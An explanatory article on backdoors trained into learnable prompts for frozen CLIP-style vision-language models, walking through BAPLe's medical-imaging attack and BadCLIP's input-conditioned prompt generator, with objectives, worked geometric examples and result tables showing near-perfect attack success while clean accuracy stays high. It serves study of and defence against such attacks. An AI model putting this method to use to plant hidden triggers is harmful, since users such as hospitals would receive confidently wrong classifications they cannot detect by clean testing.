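# Backdoors in learnable prompts for frozen multimodal models, and the risk of prompts supplied as a service

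## Frozen models, learnable prompts and backdoors

A learnable prompt is a small set of trained numbers that adapts a large pre-trained model to a new task without changing the model's own weights. Computer vision researchers adopted the technique from language processing around 2021, mainly because one copy of the large model can serve many tasks, each with its own small prompt, and training often needs only a few labelled examples per class. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained system that makes it give a wrong answer of an attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern appears in the input, while ordinary inputs still get correct answers.

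Early research on backdoors dealt with the weights of neural networks. In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) put the backdoor in the prompt instead. They froze every pre-trained parameter of an image-recognition model and trained the hidden rule into the small component that produces the prompt. A user who downloads the genuine model from its maker and checks that the file is intact is still not protected if the prompt came from somebody else. Such a small addition can have so much influence because of the way these models classify images.

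### Classifying by similarity

Most of these models are dual encoders, which consist of two neural networks, one for images (or audio) and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained both networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N pairs (32,768 in practice) and adjusted the encoders to increase the cosine similarity between the two vectors of each true pair and decrease it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

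A model trained like this can sort images into classes that nobody labelled for it. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car. The user writes a short text for each, "a photo of a cat" and so on, and the text encoder turns the texts into vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector f. The class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with f is the answer. To obtain probabilities, the model divides each similarity by a number τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax function:

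$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau\right)}$$

Here x is the image and K is the number of classes. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns during training, doesn't affect which class ranks first, but it determines how much a small lead in similarity increases a class's probability. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a class that leads another by 0.03 in cosine similarity receives about twenty times the probability (e³ ≈ 20), so a modest shift in one vector can replace one confident answer with another.

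The formula can also be read as a linear classifier whose weights are the text vectors. If all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so the model computes one weighted sum of the image features per class and picks the largest. In an ordinary linear classifier, the weights come from training on labelled images. In CLIP, the text encoder generates them from whatever text the user supplies, and Radford and colleagues compute them once per task and reuse them for every image. Changing the text therefore changes the classifier without changing any weight in either encoder.

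The wording of a prompt can noticeably change CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. This is partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds) and partly because the texts in CLIP's training data were rarely single words. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points on Caltech101, a smaller collection of object photographs. Finding good wording by trial and error takes a long time and doesn't guarantee the best result, so Zhou, Yang and colleagues trained the prompt instead.

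### From written words to trained vectors

Before the text encoder does anything else, it looks up each word or word fragment in a table and replaces it with a vector of 512 numbers. The method of Zhou and colleagues, Context Optimization or CoOp, drops the lookup for the words around the class name. In place of "a photo of a" it puts M vectors that correspond to no words at all, so that the prompt for class i becomes

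$$t_i=\{v_1,v_2,\ldots,v_M,c_i\}$$

where cᵢ is the ordinary vector (or vectors) of the class name. In the usual version all classes share the same context vectors. Training starts from random values or from the vectors of a written phrase. It runs labelled images through the similarity formula, penalises low probability for the correct class, traces that penalty back through the frozen text encoder to the context vectors, and nudges those vectors, and nothing else, so as to reduce it.

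Learning a prompt takes only a few labelled examples. Researchers call this few-shot adaptation, where a "shot" is one labelled example per class. Zhou and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots on 11 datasets. On average, two shots were enough to clearly beat hand-written prompts, and 16 shots gave a gain of around 15 points. The gains ranged from over 45 points on a set of satellite images to 4.77 on ImageNet and none on a food dataset with noisy labels. People prefer to leave the model frozen when data are scarce because retraining it can reduce accuracy. With 16 images per class on ImageNet, CoOp reached 62.95% accuracy against 58.18% for the hand-written prompt, whereas retraining CLIP's image encoder on the same images lowered accuracy to 18.28%.

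A trained prompt is not readable. When Zhou and colleagues looked for the vocabulary entries nearest to the trained vectors, they found a few that fit the task ("fluffy" and "paw" for a dataset of pets), but the strings as a whole made no sense. They also warned that the nearest words may be a poor guide to a vector's meaning. Nobody can therefore confirm that a trained prompt is harmless by reading it, as they could with "a photo of a".

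CoOp has a weakness, which the same group took up a year later. A CoOp prompt fits the classes in its training data and does worse on others. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, trained prompts on half of the classes in each of the 11 datasets and then tested them on each half separately. CoOp averaged 82.69% on the classes it had trained on and 63.22% on the new ones; hand-written prompts managed 69.34% and 74.22%. Their remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small neural network that takes the image's feature vector as input and produces one further vector, π(x), which the method adds to every context vector:

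$$v_m(x)=v_m+\pi(x)$$

Each image thus gets its own prompt, and so its own linear classifier. Accuracy on new classes rose to 71.69%, while accuracy on the old ones fell by about two points. The gain on new classes does not seem to come from extra capacity. Lengthening CoOp's prompt from 4 vectors to 60 gives it nearly as many trained parameters as CoCoOp. On ImageNet, this lowered CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 67.88% to 65.34%, while CoCoOp reached 70.43%. CoCoOp is slower, however, because the text encoder has to process a new set of prompts for every image.

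A CoOp-style prompt is a fixed prompt, which stays the same for every input after training, while a CoCoOp-style prompt is an input-conditioned prompt, which changes with the image. This difference is important for backdoors because a prompt that depends on the image can also depend on a pattern that an attacker has added to it.

Prompts can also be added to the image branch. A vision transformer, the usual design for a large image encoder, cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, froze the transformer and inserted extra trained tokens into that sequence, either before the first layer only or before every layer. Their models had no text encoder to provide classifier weights, so they trained a small linear output layer along with the tokens.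 The version with tokens at every layer beat full retraining on 20 of 24 tasks. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, note that researchers often use "visual prompt tuning" and "visual prompting" interchangeably. They reserve the first term for trained tokens inside the network and use the second for changes to the pixels. They also use "fixed" for prompts that nobody trains, such as a box that a user draws around an object.

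These prompts are small. Four context vectors of 512 numbers each contain 2,048 trained values, which take up about eight kilobytes at four bytes per number. The frozen CLIP model in the CoCoOp experiments has about 150 million parameters, roughly 73,000 for each trained value.

| Method | What the trainer adjusts | Trained values | Frozen model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 4 context vectors | 2,048 | 150 million | 0.0014% |
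| CoCoOp | 4 context vectors and the small network | 34,816 | 150 million | 0.023% |
| Visual prompt tuning, first layer | 50 tokens | about 38,000 | 86 million | 0.04% |
| Visual prompt tuning, every layer | 50 tokens per layer | about 460,000 | 86 million | 0.53% |

The figures for visual prompt tuning leave out the output layer, whose size depends on the number of classes.

### What a backdoor is

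*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the usual definition of a backdoor, in the context of companies that outsource model training. A backdoored model performs well on most inputs, including the user's held-out test data, but fails on inputs that contain a trigger, a secret property chosen by the attacker. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a classifier for American street signs mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Later attacks have also used noise spread over the whole image, too faint for a person to notice.

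An attacker may be content with any error, but work on prompts mostly concerns attacks with a single wrong answer picked in advance, the target class. Write h for the adapted model, B(x) for the image x with the trigger added, y for the correct class and t for the target class. The attacker wants

$$h(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad h(B(x))=t$$

for as many images as possible. Gu and colleagues pursued both aims by slipping triggered images with false labels into the training data, so that a single training run taught the network its proper task and the exception together. Nothing in this recipe requires that the trainable numbers be the weights of the model. They can be the numbers in a prompt.

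Nearly every experiment in the field reports two measures, one for each half of the attacker's aim. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it has to be compared with the clean accuracy of a backdoor-free prompt trained on the same data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical imaging models, calls it backdoor accuracy. If the test includes images that really belong to the target class, even a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger will score above zero, and with two equally common classes it will score 50%. A high rate also does not by itself show that the prompt is at fault, because a single noise pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with.

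A buyer cannot find a well-made backdoor by testing a model on clean data. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the buyer keeps some labelled data secret, measures the delivered model's accuracy on them, and rejects the model if it scores below a set threshold. This is a sensible check against a lazy or incompetent trainer, but clean accuracy depends only on the answers to clean inputs. Two models that agree on all of those get the same score, however differently they behave when the trigger is present. A larger clean test set only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. The attacker does not need to see the secret data, because the attack trains the model to perform well on ordinary inputs as well as to misbehave on triggered ones. In the street-sign experiments, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. A clumsy attack might lower it enough for the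 buyer to notice, but the buyer cannot rely on that. To expose a competent attack, the test data would have to contain the trigger, and only the attacker knows what it looks like.

Backdoors are closely related to three other kinds of attack. An adversarial example exploits an error already present in a model that was trained without tampering. The attacker alters the input until the answer changes, and doesn't interfere with training. A written prompt injection is text planted in material that a language model processes, which the model then treats as an instruction. A learnable prompt, by contrast, contains no text, and the attacker does the work during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the American standards institute NIST, also distinguishes between these attacks. A summary by the OECD lists prompt injection among attacks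 on generative AI, and lists evasion (the family that includes adversarial examples) and poisoning among attacks on predictive systems. Ordinary data poisoning corrupts the training examples so that the finished model makes more mistakes on normal inputs, which a test on clean data can detect.

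## How a fixed prompt can carry a backdoor

A fixed prompt yields the same text vectors whether or not an image contains a trigger, so the trigger can only change the image's vector. A backdoor in a fixed prompt therefore depends on where the text vectors lie. The vectors of ordinary images must still be closest to the text vector of their correct class, while the vectors of images with the trigger must be closest to the text vector of the target class.

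Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) trained backdoored prompts for medical image models in *BAPLe*. Their method trains context vectors as CoOp does, but adds one term to the training objective and trains a trigger at the same time. Some of the same researchers repeated the experiments two years later in *BAPLe++*.

### An objective with two parts

In BAPLe, the attacker has full access to the pre-trained model and a small set of labelled images for the task. The attacker divides the images into a clean group D_c and a much smaller poisoned group D_p. Training then looks for the solution of

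$$\min_{P,\,\delta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\lambda_c\,L\big(h_P(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\lambda_p\,L\big(h_P(B(x)),\,t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad B(x)=(x+\delta)\oplus q$$

P is the set of context vectors in front of every class name, and h_P(x) is the frozen model's class probabilities for image x with that prompt. As before, y is the correct class, t is the target class and B(x) is the image with the trigger added. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the desired class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

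The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean examples. It is the objective CoOp minimises, and an honest trainer would use only this sum. The second sum adds the trigger to each image in D_p, replaces the correct label with the target class t, and penalises any other answer. A prompt that makes the model answer t every time would satisfy the second sum, but the first sum rules it out because it would misclassify the clean images of all other classes.

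The weights λ_c and λ_p determine how much each kind of error counts. Khan and colleagues leave them out in BAPLe++. Their training algorithm averages the errors on clean and triggered images separately, so the few triggered images together count as much as the clean ones.

Training adjusts only the symbols under "min". The algorithm updates the prompt as CoOp does. In the same step, it traces the loss back through the frozen image encoder to the noise δ and moves the noise slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

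The two constraints describe the trigger. The noise δ has one value for each colour channel of each pixel, and ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest of these values, ignoring sign. Hanif and colleagues set the limit ε to 8/255, so the noise changes no colour value by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. If an update takes a value beyond the limit, the algorithm resets it to the limit. They use the same noise for every image, whatever its class. The symbol ⊕ stands for pasting a small patch q onto the image. In BAPLe, the patch is a square of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom-left corner, containing a logo or text like those often found on medical images. Training does not alter the patch, and the limit ε does not apply to it. A person can see the patch but may well take it for an ordinary label, so the paper's description of the noise as "imperceptible" does not apply to the whole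 trigger.

The two sums can both be small only if the trigger changes the image's vector. If B(x) and x had the same vector, the model would give the same answer for both under any fixed prompt. This is why the noise is trained together with the prompt. Training adjusts the noise to shift image vectors towards places where the text vectors can produce the wrong answer, and adjusts the prompt to put the text vectors where the noise can shift the image vectors.

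### A worked example in two dimensions

Real image and text vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a single angle can describe each vector. Suppose a model has to tell dogs from cats, and a typical dog image lies at 90° and a typical cat image at 0°. A clean prompt puts the text vector for "dog" at 90° and the one for "cat" at 0°. The attacker's trigger moves a dog image from 90° to 70°. With the clean prompt, the model still answers "dog", because the image is 20° from "dog" and 70° from "cat".

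Now suppose the attacker's training moves "dog" to 100° and "cat" to 50°. A clean dog image is 10° from "dog" and 40° from "cat", and a clean cat image is 50° from "cat" and 100° from "dog", so the model still classifies both correctly. But the triggered dog image is 20° from "cat" and 30° from "dog", so the model answers "cat". The training moved only the text vectors, so the triggered image's vector is the same as it was with the honest prompt.

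| Prompt | Image | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "cat" | Answer | Probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Clean dog (90°) | 1.000 | 0.000 | dog | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Honest | Clean cat (0°) | 0.000 | 1.000 | cat | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Honest | Triggered dog (70°) | 0.940 | 0.342 | dog | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Backdoored | Clean dog (90°) | 0.985 | 0.766 | dog | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Backdoored | Clean cat (0°) | −0.174 | 0.643 | cat | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
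| Backdoored | Triggered dog (70°) | 0.866 | 0.940 | cat | 0.0006 |

The last column multiplies the cosines by 100 (a temperature of 0.01) before the softmax, the value that *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives for CLIP. For the triggered dog, the cosine for "cat" is only 0.074 higher than the cosine for "dog", so a softmax without the multiplier would give "cat" a probability of 52%. With the multiplier, the gap becomes 7.4 and the odds are about 1,600 to 1, so the model gives "cat" 99.94%. A user who checks the model's confidence would see nothing unusual about the wrong answer.

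The backdoor narrows the margin for clean dogs. With two classes, the boundary between the answers lies halfway between the text vectors. The clean prompt puts it at 45°, which is 45° from both typical dogs and typical cats. The backdoored prompt moves it to 75°. This puts the triggered dog, at 70°, on the cat side, but it also leaves clean dogs, at 90°, only 15° from the boundary.

This is a problem for the attacker because real images of dogs do not all have the same vector. Suppose the vectors' angles follow a normal distribution around 90° with a standard deviation of 10°. About 3 clean dog images in a million fall on the wrong side of the boundary with the honest prompt, compared with 6.7% with the backdoored prompt. If the trigger turns every dog image's vector by 20°, the attack succeeds on 69% of them. This would be a rather poor backdoor, and moving the boundary further would raise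 the success rate but lower clean accuracy even more.

In the example, the backdoored prompt lets a much weaker trigger change the answer. The trigger has to turn a typical dog image by more than 15°, compared with more than 45° with the honest prompt.

### Why more dimensions lower the price

In two dimensions, the trigger can only turn dog images towards cat images, but with a third dimension, it can turn them in a direction unrelated to the difference between dogs and cats.

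Give each vector three coordinates, the first for cats, the second for dogs and the third for a direction in which clean images do not vary at all. A clean cat image is (1, 0, 0) and a clean dog image is (0, 1, 0). The trigger again turns the dog image by 20°, but this time towards the third axis, to (0, 0.940, 0.342). The attacker's prompt tilts both text vectors by 70°, "cat" towards the third axis and "dog" away from it:

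$$w_{\text{cat}}=(0.342,\;0,\;0.940),\qquad w_{\text{dog}}=(0,\;0.342,\;-0.940)$$

A clean dog image has a cosine of 0.342 with "dog" and 0 with "cat". With the trigger added, the cosine is 0 with "dog" and 0.321 with "cat". Multiplying by 100 gives leads of 34 and 32, so the model is very confident in both the right answer and the wrong one.

The tilt has almost no effect on how clean images are classified. A clean image has 0 as its third coordinate, so the tilt multiplies its cosine with each class by 0.342. This doesn't change which cosine is larger, so the boundary between clean dogs and clean cats remains at 45°. If the dogs vary by the same 10° as before, but only between the dog and cat directions, about 3 in a million are misclassified, as with the honest prompt, while the attack succeeds on all of them. The same method works with more than two classes. The text vector of the target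 class tilts towards the trigger's direction and all the others tilt away from it, so one trigger causes images of every class to be classified as the target.

Real images, however, vary at least slightly in most directions. In the example, a clean dog image that tilts by more than about 10° towards the third axis gets the answer "cat". If clean dog images typically vary by 2° in that direction, hardly any will tilt that far, but if they vary by 10°, about 15% will. An attacker therefore wants a direction in which clean images vary little, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has far more of these.

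Theoretical work on linear classifiers supports this account. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers clean data that occupy only s of the d available dimensions, and a trigger that adds a vector at right angles to all of them. It proves that training on a mixture of clean and triggered examples will, with high probability, produce a classifier that is accurate on clean data and wrong on most triggered data. The attacker needs a minimum number of triggered examples, but these can be a tiny share of the training set. The attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions the data occupy, because a random direction will probably work if d is large enough. The required d grows roughly in proportion to s log s divided by the square of the margin between the classes.

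Later results cover data that vary a little in every direction. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, found that the best trigger of a given size points in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data lie entirely within a subspace, a trigger that moves inputs out of it can succeed however small it is. Their analysis also applies when the classifier's input is the output of another network, as in a dual encoder with a frozen image encoder.

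Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved for one type of linear model that the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to distinguish two classes of small photographs with 5% of the training set poisoned. They also point out that in high dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so a trigger chosen without regard to the classes will barely overlap with the differences between them.

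None of these theorems was proved for prompts. An attacker who trains a prompt has an advantage over the attacker in the theorems, who only supplies poisoned data while somebody else does the training. Two other differences hinder the attacker. The theorems let training choose any weights for the linear classifier, and they assume that the trigger adds the same vector to every input. In a dual encoder, the noise passes through the frozen image encoder, which may shift different images in different directions.

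The text vectors are also constrained, because all classes share the context vectors P. If a change in P added the same vector g to every text vector, then, ignoring the rescaling to length 1, every class's score for an image would change by the same amount, f·g, and the ranking would stay the same. To create a backdoor, the change in P must move the target class's text vector differently from the others. This is possible only because the encoder's response to the context depends on the class name that follows. Experiments are needed to show whether the text vectors can be moved differently enough for an attack to work.

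### BAPLe's results and their reproduction

Hanif and colleagues tested the attack on four medical dual encoders. MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP on many kinds of captioned medical images, and PLIP and QuiltNet on histopathology images, which show tissue under a microscope. The first two classified images from three chest X-ray datasets (COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC), and the other two classified images from three tissue datasets (Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath), which makes twelve pairings of model and dataset.

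For each pairing, Hanif and colleagues trained prompts on 32 images per class. They told the paper's reviewers that they used 16 context vectors and went through the training images 50 times. They give the poisoning rate as 5%, although the paper's example, 8 images out of 288, comes to just under 3%. They used every class as the target in turn and published averages over all targets.

The table compares the results with those in BAPLe++, where Khan and colleagues reran the attack with the same number of images per class, poisoning rate, noise limit and patch size. All figures are proportions between 0 and 1. The "clean prompt" is one that Hanif and colleagues trained without poisoned images.

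| Model and dataset | Clean prompt: accuracy | BAPLe: clean accuracy | BAPLe: attack success | BAPLe++: clean accuracy | BAPLe++: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.994 | 0.813 | 0.996 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.603 | 0.610 | 0.965 | 0.610 | 0.995 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.585 | 0.472 | 0.991 | 0.472 | 0.991 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 0.843 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
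| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.998 | 0.636 | 0.999 |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.996 | 0.368 | 0.996 |
| PLIP, Kather | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.987 | 0.878 | 0.982 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 0.811 | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.834 | 0.964 |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.968 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.893 | 0.955 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.918 | 0.810 | 0.905 |
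| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.948 | 0.903 | 0.820 |

The attack succeeded on at least 90% of triggered images in every pairing in 2024, and in all but one in 2026. The exception was QuiltNet on DigestPath, where the rate fell from 94.8% to 82.0%. In BAPLe++, Khan and colleagues excluded images that already belonged to the target class, so those images did not inflate the success rate. Hanif and colleagues do not describe this exclusion, but they probably made it too. In one of their runs on Kather, which has nine classes, the attack failed and the success rate was 0.8%, far lower than it would have been if they had counted such images.

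The backdoored prompt's clean accuracy was mostly close to that of the clean prompt. Excluding MedCLIP on MIMIC, the difference in 2024 ranged from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 3.8. There is no obvious reason for a backdoor to improve accuracy by several points, so the gains probably reflect variation between training runs with so few images. A loss of one or two points therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor reduced accuracy.

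Clean accuracy fell much further for MedCLIP on MIMIC than for any other pairing, from 0.585 to 0.472. Khan and colleagues attribute at least part of the loss to the attack, because a prompt they trained to remove the backdoor regained some of the accuracy. Simpler, untrained triggers did little damage to clean accuracy in this pairing, but they succeeded less than 30% of the time. This trade-off resembles the one in the two-dimensional example, although nobody has shown that the geometry causes it. A hospital that expected an accuracy near 0.585 might well reject this prompt, but a hospital with no clean prompt for comparison might conclude that the task was hard. The task evidently is hard for BioMedCLIP, whose clean prompt reached only 0.351 on the same dataset.

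BAPLe++ confirms that the attack can be repeated, but it is not an independent test, since several researchers worked on both papers. Khan and colleagues also took the accuracy of the clean prompts from the 2024 paper instead of training new ones, so small differences between the clean and backdoored prompts may come from the change in set-up. In three of the twelve pairings, both figures match those of 2024 to the third decimal place. This would be unlikely if the researchers had drawn new training images, but it could happen if they reused the original code and random settings.

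In further runs by Hanif and colleagues with PLIP on the Kather dataset, the attack worked whichever of the nine classes was the target. The success rate ranged from 0.969 to 0.999 and clean accuracy from 0.899 to 0.926. The position of the patch also made little difference, with a success rate of at least 0.970 at all nine positions tested.

The limit on the noise mattered more. When Hanif and colleagues raised it from 8 to 32 steps on the colour scale, clean accuracy dropped from 0.913 to 0.851, and at 128 steps it was 0.367, while the attack succeeded essentially every time. Flynn and colleagues found the opposite in their models, where a stronger trigger during training led to higher clean accuracy. They explain that strongly triggered examples lie so far from the clean ones that the model can fit them with little effect on the rest. However, their trigger had a fixed direction, whereas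 the noise in BAPLe changes during training and reaches the classifier only through the image encoder. Their theory may also not extend to noise strong enough to obscure the picture.

Hanif and colleagues plotted the vectors of clean and triggered images with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that close neighbours stay together. In many older backdoor attacks, triggered images form a single cluster, but here they formed several clusters in a new arrangement. Khan and colleagues found the same and suggest that the prompt is the reason, because if the text vectors have moved towards the triggered images, those images do not all have to gather in one place. In the worked example, too, the triggered dog at 70° is still much closer to the clean dogs at 90° than to the cats at 0°. However, t-SNE distorts larger distances, so a plot can make this explanation plausible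 but cannot establish it.

In the reviews that the medical imaging conference MICCAI published with the paper, one reviewer noted that the trained prompt seemed to be the main difference from older attacks, yet no experiment measured its effect separately from that of the trigger. Hanif and colleagues replied that they had set out to show that the prompt-training stage is vulnerable, and that the simplicity of the attack underlined this. Their reply describes their aim fairly but leaves open how much of the attack's success is due to the prompt. Two of the three senior reviewers recommended acceptance. The third recommended rejection, saying that such attacks are not a common concern in medical imaging and that he or she could not imagine a common situation in which they would be useful.

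## Prompts that change with the input

With a fixed prompt, a trigger can change the image's vector but not the text vectors. If the prompt is conditioned on the input, the model computes new text vectors for every image, so a trigger in the image can change them too. Bai and colleagues designed BadCLIP to exploit this. They posted the paper in 2023 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

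### How the trigger reaches the text encoder

BadCLIP follows the design of CoCoOp, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed to make learnable prompts work better on new classes. The frozen image encoder turns an image x into a vector f(x). A small trained network h, the prompt generator, takes this vector as input and outputs the context vectors. The frozen text encoder g combines the context vectors with each class name cᵢ and produces one text vector per class. The model then compares these text vectors with f(x) as usual:

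$$\tilde p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos\left(g(h_\theta(x),c_i),\,f(x)\right)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos\left(g(h_\theta(x),c_j),\,f(x)\right)/\tau\right)}$$

Here θ stands for the generator's trained values. The image x appears in both arguments of the cosine, whereas with a fixed prompt it would appear only in f(x).

The generator is a simple two-layer network. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the first layer reduces the image vector from 512 entries to 32, the network replaces negative values with zero, and the second layer expands the result back to 512 entries. The two layers' 32,768 weights make up all but 2,048 of the values that CoCoOp trains.

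The training objective has the same two parts as BAPLe's:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\tilde p(y\mid x)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\tilde p(t\mid x+\delta)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Each term is an average over the training images. Bai and colleagues make the trigger fainter than BAPLe's by limiting the noise to 4 steps on the 0–255 colour scale, half of BAPLe's limit, and adding no visible patch. On three datasets, raising the limit above one step barely changed clean accuracy or attack success.

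The noise affects the loss on triggered images by two routes. It changes the image vector directly, as in BAPLe, and it changes the generator's output, which the text encoder turns into different text vectors. Training can therefore adjust the noise to move the image's vector towards the target class, or to move the target class's text vector towards the image. Bai and colleagues found that the two vectors were most similar on average when the trigger had shifted both.

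The trigger still has to change the image's vector, because the generator has no other input. But the change can be small and need not bring the image closer to the target class, as long as the generator turns it into a large change in the prompt. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) retrained the attack and saw this pattern. In their plots, the vectors of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, while the generator's outputs for triggered images formed a tight cluster.

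In the earlier example, with dogs at 90° and cats at 0°, a fixed backdoored prompt had to move the boundary between the two answers from 45° to 75°, which left clean dogs only 15° away from it. A generator can keep the text vectors at 90° and 0° for an image at 90°, and move "cat" to 70° for an image at 70°, where the triggered dog lies. Typical clean dogs then keep their wide margin. Fixed text vectors form a linear classifier with flat boundaries, while text vectors that depend on the image let the boundary bend around the triggered images. A clean dog whose vector lay at 70° would also get the answer "cat", so the attacker still needs a trigger that moves images to where clean images are rare.

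### Training the trigger before the generator

Bai and colleagues first train only the noise for three passes through the training images, keeping the generator fixed at random values. They then train both together for another ten passes. They introduced this warm-up because training both from the start gave worse results, possibly because the two parts of the objective conflict.

The warm-up mainly improves accuracy on clean images. In the supplement to their paper, Bai and colleagues report that it raised average clean accuracy from 78.10% to 79.55% on the classes used in training and from 67.80% to 69.86% on new ones. The attack success rate hardly changed, going from 99.64% to 99.52% on the training classes and from 98.43% to 99.02% on new ones. They attribute the improvement to a better starting point for joint training. A generator given untrained noise may have to become very sensitive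 to small differences between images, which would also disturb its output for clean ones.

### Results on seen and unseen classes

An attacker who sells or shares prompts may not have data from the buyer's task. Bai and colleagues therefore considered four kinds of training data an attacker might have: images of the same classes as the buyer's, images of other classes from the same dataset, images from a different dataset, and images in a different style.

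For the first two cases, they used the 11 datasets from the CoOp and CoCoOp experiments and split each dataset's classes in half. They trained on 16 labelled images for each class in one half, the "seen" classes, and tested on both halves. The target was the first class in the training set. The table gives their results in per cent, averaged over three training runs, next to the clean accuracy of a CoCoOp prompt without a backdoor.

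| Dataset | Seen: CoCoOp accuracy | Seen: BadCLIP accuracy | Seen: attack success | Unseen: CoCoOp accuracy | Unseen: BadCLIP accuracy | Unseen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.98 | 75.67 | 99.90 | 70.43 | 70.33 | 99.40 |
| Caltech101 | 97.96 | 97.83 | 99.70 | 93.81 | 93.43 | 99.23 |
| OxfordPets | 95.20 | 93.87 | 98.70 | 97.69 | 84.03 | 99.23 |
| StanfordCars | 70.49 | 70.10 | 99.80 | 73.59 | 72.63 | 99.80 |
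| Flowers102 | 94.87 | 93.13 | 99.90 | 71.75 | 73.53 | 99.93 |
| Food101 | 90.70 | 89.60 | 99.07 | 91.29 | 90.60 | 98.73 |
| FGVCAircraft | 33.41 | 34.17 | 99.93 | 23.71 | 31.83 | 99.43 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 79.74 | 78.70 | 99.70 | 76.86 | 76.53 | 99.30 |
| DTD (textures) | 77.01 | 74.93 | 98.93 | 56.00 | 49.77 | 96.93 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.49 | 86.33 | 99.27 | 60.04 | 53.40 | 97.73 |
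| UCF101 (human actions) | 82.33 | 80.70 | 99.77 | 73.45 | 72.37 | 99.47 |
| Average | 80.47 | 79.55 | 99.52 | 71.69 | 69.86 | 99.02 |

On classes seen in training, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about one point on average and by no more than 2.1 points on any dataset. The backdoored prompt was still 10 points more accurate than a hand-written one, so a buyer would have a good reason to use it. The attack worked almost as well on unseen classes as on seen ones.

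In this last result, the unseen test used pictures of new classes, but the target class came from the seen half. Jindal and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, report adding the target class to the list of possible answers for the unseen test. A model can only answer with a class on its list, so the attack can work only if the user's task includes the target class. If an attacker trains a generator to make the model answer "pizza" and the user sorts photographs of aircraft, the model cannot give that answer.

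Jindal and colleagues, who work at different institutions from Bai and colleagues, independently trained BadCLIP on ten of the 11 datasets, leaving out StanfordCars. The attack's success rate averaged 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones, where the lowest rate was 90.16%, for textures. These rates are somewhat below the original result, but the attack is still very effective.

### Why the fixed prompt fails on new classes

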